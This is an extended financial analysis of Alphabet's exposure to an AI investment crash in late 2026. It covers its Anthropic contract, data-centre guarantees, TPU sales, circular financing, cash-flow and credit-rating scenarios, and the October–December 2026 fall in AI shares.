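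Alphabet could clarify how Anthropic's failure would affect it, but has not. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". The firm also calculated that Google's contract with Anthropic is worth about 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue. The contract is worth about 13% of Cloud's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Losing Anthropic would therefore badly hurt Cloud's growth but leave most of Alphabet's current income untouched.

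### Could Anthropic keep paying?

If Anthropic spends less than the contract's minimum, it has to pay Google the difference, and it can cancel only if Google seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach. But as Zinner notes, a right to payment does not guarantee that the customer will have the money.

Anthropic's finances have improved a lot since the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58%. Revenue rose 47% that quarter from the previous one, but computing costs rose 77%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

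Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay, even though they look far worse than this. In the first nine months of 2026 it took a $94.3 billion charge because investors valued the company more highly, which raised the value of notes that Amazon can convert into Anthropic shares. The charge added to Anthropic's reported loss but used no cash.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within twelve months. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering. It received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google. Added to the September balance, this would come to roughly $250 billion before subtracting fees and the autumn's spending.

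If Anthropic's revenue then fell by half, to about $34 billion a year, it would be about $36 billion short of that year's commitments, before salaries and other costs. Its savings could cover a gap of that size for several years, but the bills will grow, since more than $800 billion of its commitments fall due after September 2027. Like Amazon in February 2000, Anthropic raised its money while investors were still willing to invest.

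Over the next year or two, Anthropic would therefore be more likely to cut its spending to the minimum and take less of the capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 than to default suddenly. The amount it pays for that capacity still depends on how much its suppliers deliver and on what terms. Google could lose tens of billions of dollars of expected revenue without Anthropic breaking any promise.

### Guarantees for other companies' data centres

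Google would lose money more directly if it had to honour its guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly report that these guarantees came to $98.5 billion at the end of September 2026. They include backstops, which are promises to pay a data centre's bills if its tenant does not.

In an invented example, a developer wants to borrow $1 billion to build a data centre, which a young AI company will rent for $150 million a year for ten years. Banks doubt that the tenant will last that long, so they refuse. Google then promises to cover the rent if the tenant stops paying, and the banks agree to lend because they trust Google to pay. If the tenant pays for all ten years, the promise costs Google nothing. If the tenant fails after three years, Google owes $150 million a year for the remaining seven, or $1.05 billion in all, unless someone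 else rents the building.

A guarantee like this lets Google get data centres built without paying for them itself. It would have to pay later if a tenant failed, which is most likely in a slump, when new tenants are hard to find.

The total is about a fifth of Google's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate, a bigger share than Lucent's customer credit was of its revenue before the dot-com crash. But Lucent was short of cash, and rent falls due gradually. If every tenant failed at once and the bills were spread evenly over ten years, Google would pay about $10 billion a year, less than 6% of the cash its operations generated in the twelve months to September 2026. That would be expensive, but it would not threaten the company unless much else had gone wrong.

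### Selling chips

The TPU systems that Google has begun selling combine chips with storage, networking and software, according to Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, but Google did not publish the amount.

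Selling chips is safer than renting them out in one way, because a customer that has already paid bears the loss if the chips stand idle. But a rental contract brings in money for years, while a seller has to find new orders every quarter.

If the orders stopped, Google would be left with its inventory, which Rijo put at $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Google could use many of the unsold TPUs in its own data centres, whereas Cisco had little use for its surplus components in 2001. Even if the whole inventory became worthless, Google would lose about a third of one quarter's operating profit.

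One of the buyers, Crux AI, is a joint venture between Google, which has a minority stake, and the investment firm Blackstone. It buys TPUs and rents them out. Its $16.8 billion contract with Google makes up about 3% of Alphabet's backlog.

Crux has borrowed most of its money. The partners announced the venture in May 2026 with $5 billion of equity from Blackstone. In September ten banks agreed to lend it $22 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. By the end of November it was seeking to borrow up to $29 billion, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Faisal (2026), *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. The chips and customer contracts secure the loan. None of the 500 megawatts of capacity that Crux plans for 2027 was running yet.

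If Crux failed, Blackstone and the banks would bear most of the loss, unless Google had guaranteed the debt. That would leave Google less exposed than Lucent and Nortel, which lent the money themselves. Google would still lose its stake and any orders Crux had not yet paid for. The banks might also seize the chips and rent or sell them cheaply, competing with Google's cloud business.

Other lenders have taken on similar risks. In June 2026 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned $36 billion debt deal in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, the chip designer that works with Google and Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is added to the debt each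 quarter, so Anthropic can postpone paying the interest too. Google is better protected because others are lending the money, but its chip sales depend on their willingness to keep lending.

### Shares in Anthropic and SpaceX

Google also owns part of some of the companies it does business with. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, in addition to its earlier investments, and promised to invest up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. Any purchase under that option would reduce the $20 billion commitment.

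Anthropic has not disclosed how many shares Google bought in November, and Alphabet does not publish the value of its stake in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies were worth about 31% of its annual revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so its Anthropic stake was worth at most that much at the time.

American accounting rules require companies to include most changes in the value of their shareholdings in profit, even if they haven't sold any shares. Alphabet's non-operating income went from a gain of $12.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to an expense of $8.2 billion a year later. The main reason was an $8.7 billion loss on equity securities, which reduced net profit by $6.7 billion after tax, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Earnings per share fell to $2.12 from $9.11 in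 the previous quarter, when the same rules had produced a huge gain.

Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, attributed the loss to Google's stake in SpaceX and dismissed it as "accounting noise". He is probably right that SpaceX was the cause. Accountants usually value shares in an unlisted company at the last price anyone paid, and Anthropic did not sell shares at a new price during the quarter, so Google's Anthropic shares are unlikely to explain the loss. Amazon, which also owns Anthropic shares, changed the value of its preferred stock holdings by only $39 million.

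The loss was on paper because Google still owned the shares, and the fall in their value took no cash from it. Suppose Google bought shares for $10 billion, and they rose to $40 billion and then fell to $30 billion. Google would report a $10 billion loss but still be $20 billion ahead. The loss would become real if Google sold the shares for less than it had paid, or if the company failed and the shares became worthless. Investors who ignore this loss should also ignore the much larger gains that came before it.

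These swings could become larger now that Anthropic is listed. It went public at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That was 41% more than investors had paid in May and June, so Alphabet will probably report another large gain for the last quarter of 2026, though it could lose that gain in a few weeks.

Google's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX are connected. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from a SpaceX subsidiary, and Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly payments at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic needed to save money, it would have good reason to cancel its SpaceX contracts first, because it cannot easily get out of its contracts with Google. Google would keep Anthropic as a customer, but its SpaceX shares would probably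 lose value.

### Money that goes in a circle

Google invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing from Google. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the supplier's revenue may be its own money coming back. It works like this:

1. Google pays Anthropic for shares.
2. Anthropic signs a contract to buy computing from Google.
3. Google adds the contract to its backlog and builds more data centres.
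4. Anthropic uses the computing to sell more AI, which raises the value of its shares.
5. Google reports a profit on the shares, as well as revenue from the contract.

Each of these transactions can be sensible. But the backlog and the share price partly depend on the same money, so they are less independent as evidence of demand than they look.

Google appears to be financing a modest part of its business with Anthropic. If Google provided the full $30 billion in its March agreement, it would be financing about a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic has to pay it. Anthropic also received $17.0 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026, when its computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion. The charge of circularity was far stronger in the first half of 2025, when those costs were twice Anthropic's revenue and investors had to pay much of the bill.

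Suppliers still provide a lot of Anthropic's money. All seven buyers in November's private sale make chips or sell computing, and they contributed 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in that sale and the flotation combined.

The terms of Google's promise of further funding for Anthropic could also make a slump worse. Part of the money depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Google can postpone payment if Anthropic misses them. This protects Google as an investor. But Anthropic would miss its targets just when it most needed cash, and delaying the money would make it harder for one of Google's largest customers to pay.

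### Can Google find another use for the capacity?

The usual reply is that Google can rent a failed customer's capacity to someone else or use it for its own products. There was good evidence for this in late 2026. Bloomberg reported on 2 December that Meta was close to a five-year deal to rent 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux, three quarters of the capacity Crux plans for 2027. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays that Meta was also near a separate deal with Google Cloud, and that each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it would be a safer customer than most AI developers.

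How well the reply holds in a crash depends on the price. In an invented example, Google spends $10 billion on a data centre that will last six years. A customer agrees to pay $3 billion a year, of which electricity and other running costs take $0.5 billion. The customer then fails after two years:

| What happens next | Cash from the data centre over six years ($bn) | Gain or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
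| A new tenant pays the same price | 15 | +5 |
| A new tenant pays half the price | 9 | −1 |
| Nobody rents it and Google switches it off | 5 | −5 |

If Anthropic ran into trouble because a rival had better models, the rival would need more computing and Google could probably charge close to the old price. If businesses had instead decided that AI was not worth paying for, nearly every developer would be cutting back and rents would fall everywhere. Meta's negotiations show that there were other tenants in a boom, but they are much weaker evidence that there would be any in a bust. New tenants that had been using Nvidia's chips would also have to adapt their software to TPUs.

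Google's more dependable option is to use the spare capacity itself. Pichai had expected Google to be short of computing capacity throughout 2026, and Gemini could probably use much of what customers left behind. But no outside customer would be paying for that capacity, so Google would save money only if it replaced something Google would otherwise have bought. Because of Google's purchase commitments, much new capacity would also keep arriving after the customers had gone.

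## How large a fall in revenue could Google absorb?

If Google could cut its capital expenditure to $80 billion a year, it could lose roughly a third of its revenue before its business stopped covering that spending. If it spent $200 billion, its business wouldn't cover the spending even if revenue didn't fall. The outcome of a crash would therefore depend heavily on how many orders Google could cancel or postpone. The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts.

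### The calculation

In the twelve months to September 2026, Alphabet had free cash flow of $19.7 billion after capital expenditure of $159.8 billion, by Rijo's figures, so its operations generated about $179.5 billion. Suppose a crash cuts that by 30%:

$179.5 billion × 0.7 ≈ $126 billion

If Google still spent $200 billion a year on data centres and equipment, it would be $74 billion short. If it cut the spending to $80 billion, it would have $46 billion left over. The table gives free cash flow for other combinations, in billions of dollars:

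| Fall in operating cash flow | Spending $80bn | Spending $120bn | Spending $160bn | Spending $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +100 | +60 | +20 | −20 |
| 15% | +73 | +33 | −7 | −47 |
| 30% | +46 | +6 | −34 | −74 |
| 50% | +10 | −30 | −70 | −110 |

Operating cash flow would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because many of Google's costs are fixed. When Google loses $100 of search advertising revenue, it saves roughly $20 in payments to partners that send it traffic, such as phone makers, and about $15 in tax. Its cash flow falls by the other $65, unless it also cuts staff or other costs. At that rate, operating cash flow would fall by 30% if Alphabet lost about $83 billion of revenue, or 18% of the roughly $470 billion it took in over the year. Losing half of Cloud's revenue and a tenth of Search's would be about enough.

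To cover a $74 billion gap and keep paying dividends of about $12 billion a year, Google would need some $86 billion a year. The $242.5 billion of cash and securities it held in June would last almost three years, or less than two if the crash wiped out the roughly $80 billion of recent gains on shares.

In a harsher illustration, operating cash flow halves and the tenants covered by half of Google's $98.5 billion of guarantees stop paying. Covering their payments would cost Google about $5 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. With spending at $80 billion, Google would still have about $5 billion left each year, which would not cover its dividends. With spending at $200 billion, it would be $115 billion short each year and would use up its savings in about two years, even if they lost no value. Google could recover some of the guarantee payments, because after a default it may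 take over the leases and use the buildings or sublet them (Alphabet, 2026).

Alphabet would have two other bills to pay whatever the markets did. Leases that have not yet begun will cost it $130.5 billion, or nearly $9 billion a year if they average 15 years. At the end of June it owed or expected to owe $17.4 billion in fines and legal settlements, and it paid $5.2 billion of that in July.

### Advertising in earlier slumps

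A 30% fall in operating cash flow would be far worse than anything in Google's history. Its advertising revenue has never fallen over a full year. Even during the worst recession for decades, it grew 29% in 2008 and 8% in 2009, when operating cash flow also rose 19%.

The pandemic caused the sharpest drop in advertising revenue, which fell 8% year on year in the second quarter of 2020. Search revenue fell 10%, as travel companies and others stopped advertising. In the next quarter, advertising revenue was up 10% year on year. The slump of 2022 was milder but lasted longer. Advertising revenue fell 4% year on year in the last quarter of 2022 and was flat in the next. Operating cash flow for 2022 was almost the same as in 2021.

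This record strongly supports Hassabis's view that Google has a durable business, but it probably makes Google look safer than it is now. In 2009 Google could grow while advertising as a whole shrank, because it was still taking advertisers from newspapers and television. It is now so large that it has much less room to grow that way. None of these slumps coincided with a change in how search earns money, like the one AI Mode is causing. Google also had no sizeable cloud business to lose in 2009.

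Operating cash flow can also fall without a slump, as it did in the third quarter of 2026 because of changes in working capital. If customers paid late in a crash, a smaller loss of revenue than the calculation above suggests would be enough to cut operating cash flow by 30%.

### How fast could Google cut?

Google has cut its capital expenditure sharply before, by 66% from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009. Operating cash flow easily covered the spending in both years. Intel, which had higher factory costs, took two years to halve its capital expenditure after the dot-com crash, from $7.3 billion in 2001 to $3.7 billion in 2003. Meta cut its capital expenditure by about 13% in 2023, after its share price had collapsed.

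Intel is a better guide than Google's own experience in 2008, when Google had no contracts comparable to its present ones. Google must pay $213.4 billion of its purchase commitments within twelve months of September 2026. To cut capital expenditure to $80 billion in that time, it might have to cancel, postpone or resell more than $100 billion of orders. The exact amount is unknown because some of the $213.4 billion is for running costs such as electricity.

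Ordinary purchase orders are probably the easiest to cancel. Sean notes that Amazon leaves orders for its normal operations out of its published total because it can generally cancel them. Alphabet includes its open orders, which make up most of the $122.3 billion outside its longer agreements. It does not disclose how many of them it could cancel.

The long-term supply agreements are much larger and harder to judge. Alphabet warned in June that its obligations could change with the timing of deliveries, so some delay is possible. A supplier might release Google from an order if other customers were waiting, but in a crash those customers would be cancelling too.

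It is also unclear how far Google could reduce the published totals. Alphabet counts the most it could owe on its long-term agreements, but it reported counting only the minimum in its overall June total. If the total still includes only minimums, Google cannot reduce it just by ordering less.

Google has the least freedom with its energy contracts and leases. Besides their minimum payments, most energy contracts carry large fees for ending them early, and Google cannot cancel the data centre leases. It could try to resell the power or sublet the buildings. Some of Meta's cloud commitments, worth up to $14.7 billion, shrink if the supplier sells the capacity to someone else, but such a clause helps little when there are no buyers.

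The order in which Google builds makes it somewhat easier to cut spending. It buys land and puts up a building before it installs the servers and network equipment, which are the larger part of the cost. Google could therefore finish a building and leave it empty until demand returned. But it would be tempted to fill the building anyway, much as railway companies in the 1840s finished lines that they no longer expected to pay well.

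An immediate cut to $80 billion therefore seems unlikely, but so does spending $200 billion a year throughout a long slump. In a more gradual illustration, operating cash flow again falls by 30% and stays there:

| Year after the crash | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 170 | −44 |
| Second | 120 | +6 |
| Third | 80 | +46 |

Over the three years Google would roughly break even, excluding dividends, and its savings could easily cover the first year's shortfall. If it kept spending $200 billion, the three-year shortfall would be about $223 billion. Google would therefore have to cut its spending, but it could do so slowly.

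### What the cuts would cost

Staying solvent would disrupt Google's work, though not mainly because Google would have to dismiss its researchers. The $126 billion of operating cash flow in the main illustration is what remains after paying salaries. The costs that Alphabet does not charge to any division, which are mostly for shared AI research and development, came to $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $23 billion a year. Google could keep paying that through a severe slump.

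The researchers would have less new computing power. A budget of $80 billion is not far below the $91.4 billion that Google spent in 2025, but Google now has far more equipment to replace. Its depreciation was running at about $33 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and assets not yet in service could raise that by as much as $24 billion. If replacing worn-out equipment costs about as much as depreciation, as little as about $23 billion of the $80 billion would be left for expansion.

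Google would still have its many data centres, including everything it installed during the boom. It might also give its own researchers the computing power that former cloud customers had used. But Google DeepMind credited its best recent model partly to additional computing power, so a few years with little growth in computing power would probably slow its research. The commercial effect would depend on whether its rivals had to slow down too.

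### Debt and credit ratings

At the end of June, only $2.0 billion of Alphabet's notes were due within a year. Of the $20 billion of dollar notes it sold in February, $2.5 billion falls due in 2029 and the rest between 2031 and 2066, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). Nearly all the notes pay fixed interest, so a rise in rates would mainly affect new borrowing. Interest in the second quarter, including interest that Alphabet counted as part of the cost of new assets, was about $1.6 billion, or 4% of operating profit.

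Emergency credit would not help much. Alphabet's bank credit lines came to $11.7 billion in June, and it had already drawn $1.3 billion. It can also raise up to $25 billion by selling investors short-term debt called commercial paper, but only if they want to buy it.

Credit ratings affect what Google would pay to borrow more. In April 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+, its second-highest grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, its third-highest, according to Investing.com's *Moody's affirms Alphabet's Aa2 rating, citing strong financial footing* (2025). S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025) set the threshold for a downgrade at net debt equal to one year's EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and depreciation). At the time, Alphabet would have had to add more than $200 billion of net debt to reach that threshold. S&P had also warned in *Alphabet Inc* (2021)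 that more competition or regulation could weaken the business enough to lead to a downgrade.

Alphabet still had plenty of room under S&P's threshold in August 2026, even after its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. But a crash would use up that room by increasing debt and shrinking EBITDA. By a rough calculation, Google would reach the threshold after about two years if operating cash flow fell by 30%, its recent share gains disappeared and it kept spending $200 billion.

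S&P's confidence is also weaker evidence about a crash than it looks. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, points out that the large cloud companies do not publish their returns on AI investment, so S&P assumes that the investment will pay off. A crash would probably mean that it had not paid off. Even assuming success, S&P expected all six of the largest hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026).

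The rating agencies may not be counting every obligation either. In February 2026 Moody's warned that companies using leases to keep data centre liabilities off their balance sheets risked a "material" weakening of their credit, as IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reported. S&P was less worried about the leases, but its executive Mark Habib said in October that deals tied to data centres and smaller AI firms might create obligations that S&P does not capture, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

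A downgrade from AA+ to AA would by itself do Google little harm, because it would make new debt only slightly more expensive. Oracle is in a weaker position, since S&P cut it in August to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The greater danger for Google is that many companies would need money at once. 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026) reports that Moody's expects Alphabet and five other cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and to rely more on debt. If lenders became wary, Google would be one of the safest borrowers, but it could still have to pay much more to borrow than it does now.

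### Why profit would fall further than cash

If Google orders less equipment, it must still depreciate the equipment it already owns. A server that it starts using in 2026 and depreciates over six years will reduce profit until about 2032, whether or not customers want to use it.

Alphabet made about $157 billion of operating profit in the year to September 2026. In the main illustration, losing $83 billion of revenue would reduce that profit by about $66 billion, after savings on payments to partners. Depreciation on assets not yet in service could reduce it by another $24 billion. Operating profit would then be around $66 billion, down 58%, although operating cash flow would fall only 30%.

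If Google shut down equipment it no longer needed, it would also have to write off the equipment's remaining value at once. None of this would use cash, so it would not threaten solvency. During 2026 Alphabet's profit looked much healthier than its cash flow, but after a crash and a deep cut in spending, its cash flow would look much healthier than its profit. Shareholders who value the company on its profits could then suffer badly even as it built up cash.

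### What Google might gain

A crash could weaken Google's rivals. In March 2026 Axios called the AI race a "financial endurance contest" and reported that OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. If investors stopped covering such losses, OpenAI might have to raise its prices or train fewer models. But Google's advantage is less certain than when Hassabis spoke at Davos, because Anthropic has since raised enough money to operate for years, and Google now relies on outside money too.

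Equipment would probably get cheaper in a slump, since chip and memory makers would have spare capacity. Google would benefit only on purchases it had not already committed to. The contracts that protected it from shortages during the boom could keep it paying boom prices, while a competitor with fewer commitments paid less for the same parts. Google might gain more by buying unfinished data centres or whole companies, provided it had kept enough cash.

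Hiring could also become easier for Google. AI start-ups attract researchers partly by offering shares that may become very valuable, and those shares would be much less attractive after a crash. But Google also pays its staff partly in shares, which came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Alphabet's share price halved, Google would have to give staff twice as many shares to offer the same pay.

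Google had already lost senior people during the boom. In June 2026 competitors hired John Jumper and Noam Shazeer. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Alphabet's shares fell almost 7% one Monday that month, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026).

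Hassabis replied that researchers often move between the leading laboratories and that Google had attracted plenty of them too. He said Google still had the largest and broadest group of researchers, and that perhaps 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI had come from Google Brain or DeepMind. That figure is his own estimate of past work, and the people who did that work can take their knowledge elsewhere, as Shazeer's departure shows. Hassabis had made the same point at Davos about start-ups whose only real asset was their researchers.

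Two departures are weak evidence about a laboratory with thousands of staff, and a crash might have kept both men at Google by making its rivals' offers less tempting. But money is only part of what attracts researchers. Axios credited Google's cash with giving DeepMind's scientists the freedom to do research with less worry about revenue. If Google protected its finances by rationing computing power, it would weaken one of the best reasons its remaining researchers have to stay.

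## What did the fall in AI shares in late 2026 show?

Investors sold Alphabet along with other AI shares in late 2026, even though it has the kind of older business that Hassabis thought would protect it. The fall began with disappointing search revenue, so investors were doubting that business. But companies without a large older business were in much worse trouble, and by early December neither advertising nor AI funding had collapsed.

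### From October to early December

Alphabet's main shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October, the day after the company published its third-quarter results. It was their worst day since they began trading in 2004 and wiped out about $482 billion of market value, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*. The previous record was a fall of 11.6% in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) notes that only Nvidia had ever lost more value in one day.

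Four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that Thursday, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), so investors were reacting to news about Alphabet and not leaving the stock market.

The selling spread on 30 October. Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 had grown to $220 billion, and its shares fell about 2% when trading opened. That morning the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was down 2.6%, according to *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting* (Wilkins, 2026).

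Alphabet's shares recovered towards $300 in early November, according to the German article *Alphabet Aktie* (2026). They then fell 10.3% in the week to 20 November, the economist Dean Baker writes in *The AI Bubble* (2026). Early that Friday they traded at $272.17, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17* (2026). That was about 16% below their price of roughly $325 before the results.

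The following week was the American stock market's best in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). Even so, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, with one trading day left, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on course for their worst November since 2008.

Alphabet led a further rise on 30 November (CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* (2026)). Its shares gained about 7% that day, which *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) linked to its progress against rival AI developers. Two days later its non-voting Class C shares fell 2.7%. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) blamed new investment plans, which had revived worries about Alphabet's AI spending.

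AI shares fell again on 4 December, and the Nasdaq Composite closed down 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That left the index 7.6% below its close on 29 October. The index fell nearly 78% after the dot-com boom, so the autumn 2026 decline was at most a mild version of the crash that Hassabis said Google would survive.

### Why Alphabet fell

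Search was the main worry. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, called its slowdown a "material deceleration", according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). He said investors were wondering why growth in searches was no longer raising revenue as much as before. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas thought the results had revived fears that ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent were taking business from Google. Investors also feared that AI agents would do people's shopping for them, since an agent can compare and buy products without clicking on advertisements.

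Negative free cash flow made the slowdown look worse. Ryan Lee of Direxion, an investment company, called the results a "bad combination", because spending more cash than the business brings in is harder to justify when the core business isn't growing to compensate.

Alphabet also planned to keep spending heavily while borrowing was expensive. The American government's ten-year borrowing rate had topped 5.30% earlier in October, its highest level since 2002, and companies normally pay higher rates than the government.

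Even Google Cloud disappointed some investors, although its revenue of $30.7 billion beat analysts' forecast of $28.8 billion. Shmulik said large investors had been hoping for growth of more than 115%, which would have meant revenue of over $32 billion. Share prices already reflect such hopes, so a company can disappoint investors even when its sales double.

Shares can fall a long way without much change in expected profits. Analysts often value a share by multiplying the company's expected earnings per share by a number called a multiple. After the results, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, cut his target price for Alphabet from $430 to $380, and the multiple behind it from 27 to 24. Dividing each target by its multiple gives expected earnings of about $16 a share. Post still expected Google to make nearly as much money, but he thought each dollar of profit was worth less because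 highly profitable search revenue was growing more slowly. A much larger fall in the multiple caused most of the losses for Microsoft's shareholders in 2000.

Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America put Google's search business at about 10 times earnings and Alphabet as a whole at about 19 times. Energy companies, the cheapest part of the American market, were at 13 times. The low multiple for Search suggests that investors doubted how long its profits would last.

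These multiples also show how much of Alphabet's price depended on businesses other than Search. Even if Search earned all of Alphabet's profit, it would account for only 10/19 of the company's value, just over half. Most of the rest came from Cloud, and the bank also expected Google to sell $75 billion of TPUs to outside customers in 2027. If a crash convinced investors that these newer businesses were worthless, Alphabet's shares could lose about half their value with no further damage to Search.

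That is a worst case, and Cloud would probably still be worth a lot after a crash. The bank's figure for Search also depends on its estimate for Cloud, because a higher estimate for Cloud leaves less of Alphabet's price for Search.

### Did investors overreact?

Luke Lango, the analyst who called Alphabet's loss on its investments "accounting noise", thought investors were selling for the wrong reason. Gerut reports that the loss took 55 cents off earnings per share. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected $3.02. Adding back the 55 cents gives $2.67, which is still 12% below the forecast. The paper loss therefore accounts for about three fifths of the shortfall, or more if analysts had expected gains from Alphabet's investments.

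Lango also argued that Alphabet had a financing problem, not a lack of customers. This is true of Cloud, but a financing problem can hardly explain the size of the fall. Alphabet lost $482 billion of value in a day, more than twice its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Either investors had become more pessimistic about its long-run profits, or they overreacted.

Bank of America's analysis of Search is better evidence of an overreaction. The bank estimated that search growth, excluding currency movements, had slowed by three percentage points since the previous quarter. Two of those points came from a tougher comparison with the year before, so the underlying slowdown may have been only about one point. Post still recommended buying the shares, and his new price target was about a third above their closing price on 29 October.

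Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, also thought the fall was an overreaction. He told Marketplace that Google had usually worked out how to make money from new features, and that it had huge search revenue, which OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. This revenue could help Google withstand overspending on data centres.

This is essentially Hassabis's argument, and Davenport is right that Google was better protected than a company without such revenue. But Google's free cash flow was already negative, so by October it had much less of that protection left for an emergency.

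Nobody can settle the question from one quarter. Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research predicted that pessimists would call this the first quarter in which AI began to seriously hurt Search. If they are right, the fall was justified and perhaps too small, but investors who sold at $284 will have made a mistake if growth recovers as Google shows more ads in its AI answers.

### Bad news that was not about Google

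Nvidia also had problems of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and returned in November, and on 3 December senators questioned him about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The next day its shares fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Baker adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, was examining financing deals that Huang had arranged. By Baker's figures, Nvidia's shares fell 32.7% between the start of 2026 and 20 November.

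None of this is evidence against Google's business, and some of Nvidia's customers might buy TPUs instead. But Nvidia is so large that its fall lowers the indexes. According to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), Nvidia pulled the market down more than any other stock on 4 December, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day even though more of its stocks rose than fell.

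OpenAI's revenue caused concern the same day. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was bringing in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. The figure had hardly changed in two months. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, was up 15% in Tokyo before finishing the day down 7%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%.

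It is unclear whether OpenAI's shortfall is bad for Google. Xinhua mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, so customers may have preferred Gemini or Claude. Google would gain from either, since it sells computing to Anthropic, which makes Claude. But if businesses found they needed less AI than expected, Google's cloud customers would eventually cut back too.

Shares also fell in November because investors feared tougher AI regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections and expected interest rates to stay high, according to Reuters. The expectation of high rates would have hurt AI shares even if nobody had changed their mind about how much money AI would make. November's falls are therefore a poor measure of how much faith investors had lost in AI.

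### Does the argument cover other large companies?

Hassabis's reasoning should apply to any company with a profitable older business that can pay for its AI plans. In late 2026, Microsoft fit this description better than Google did. It published its results on the same evening as Alphabet, and its shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Its cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, less than half as fast as Google's.

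Cash was an important difference among the biggest spenders on AI. Microsoft's cash flow was much higher than analysts had forecast, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide between them. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports quarterly revenue of $92.3 billion, operating cash flow of $58 billion and free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

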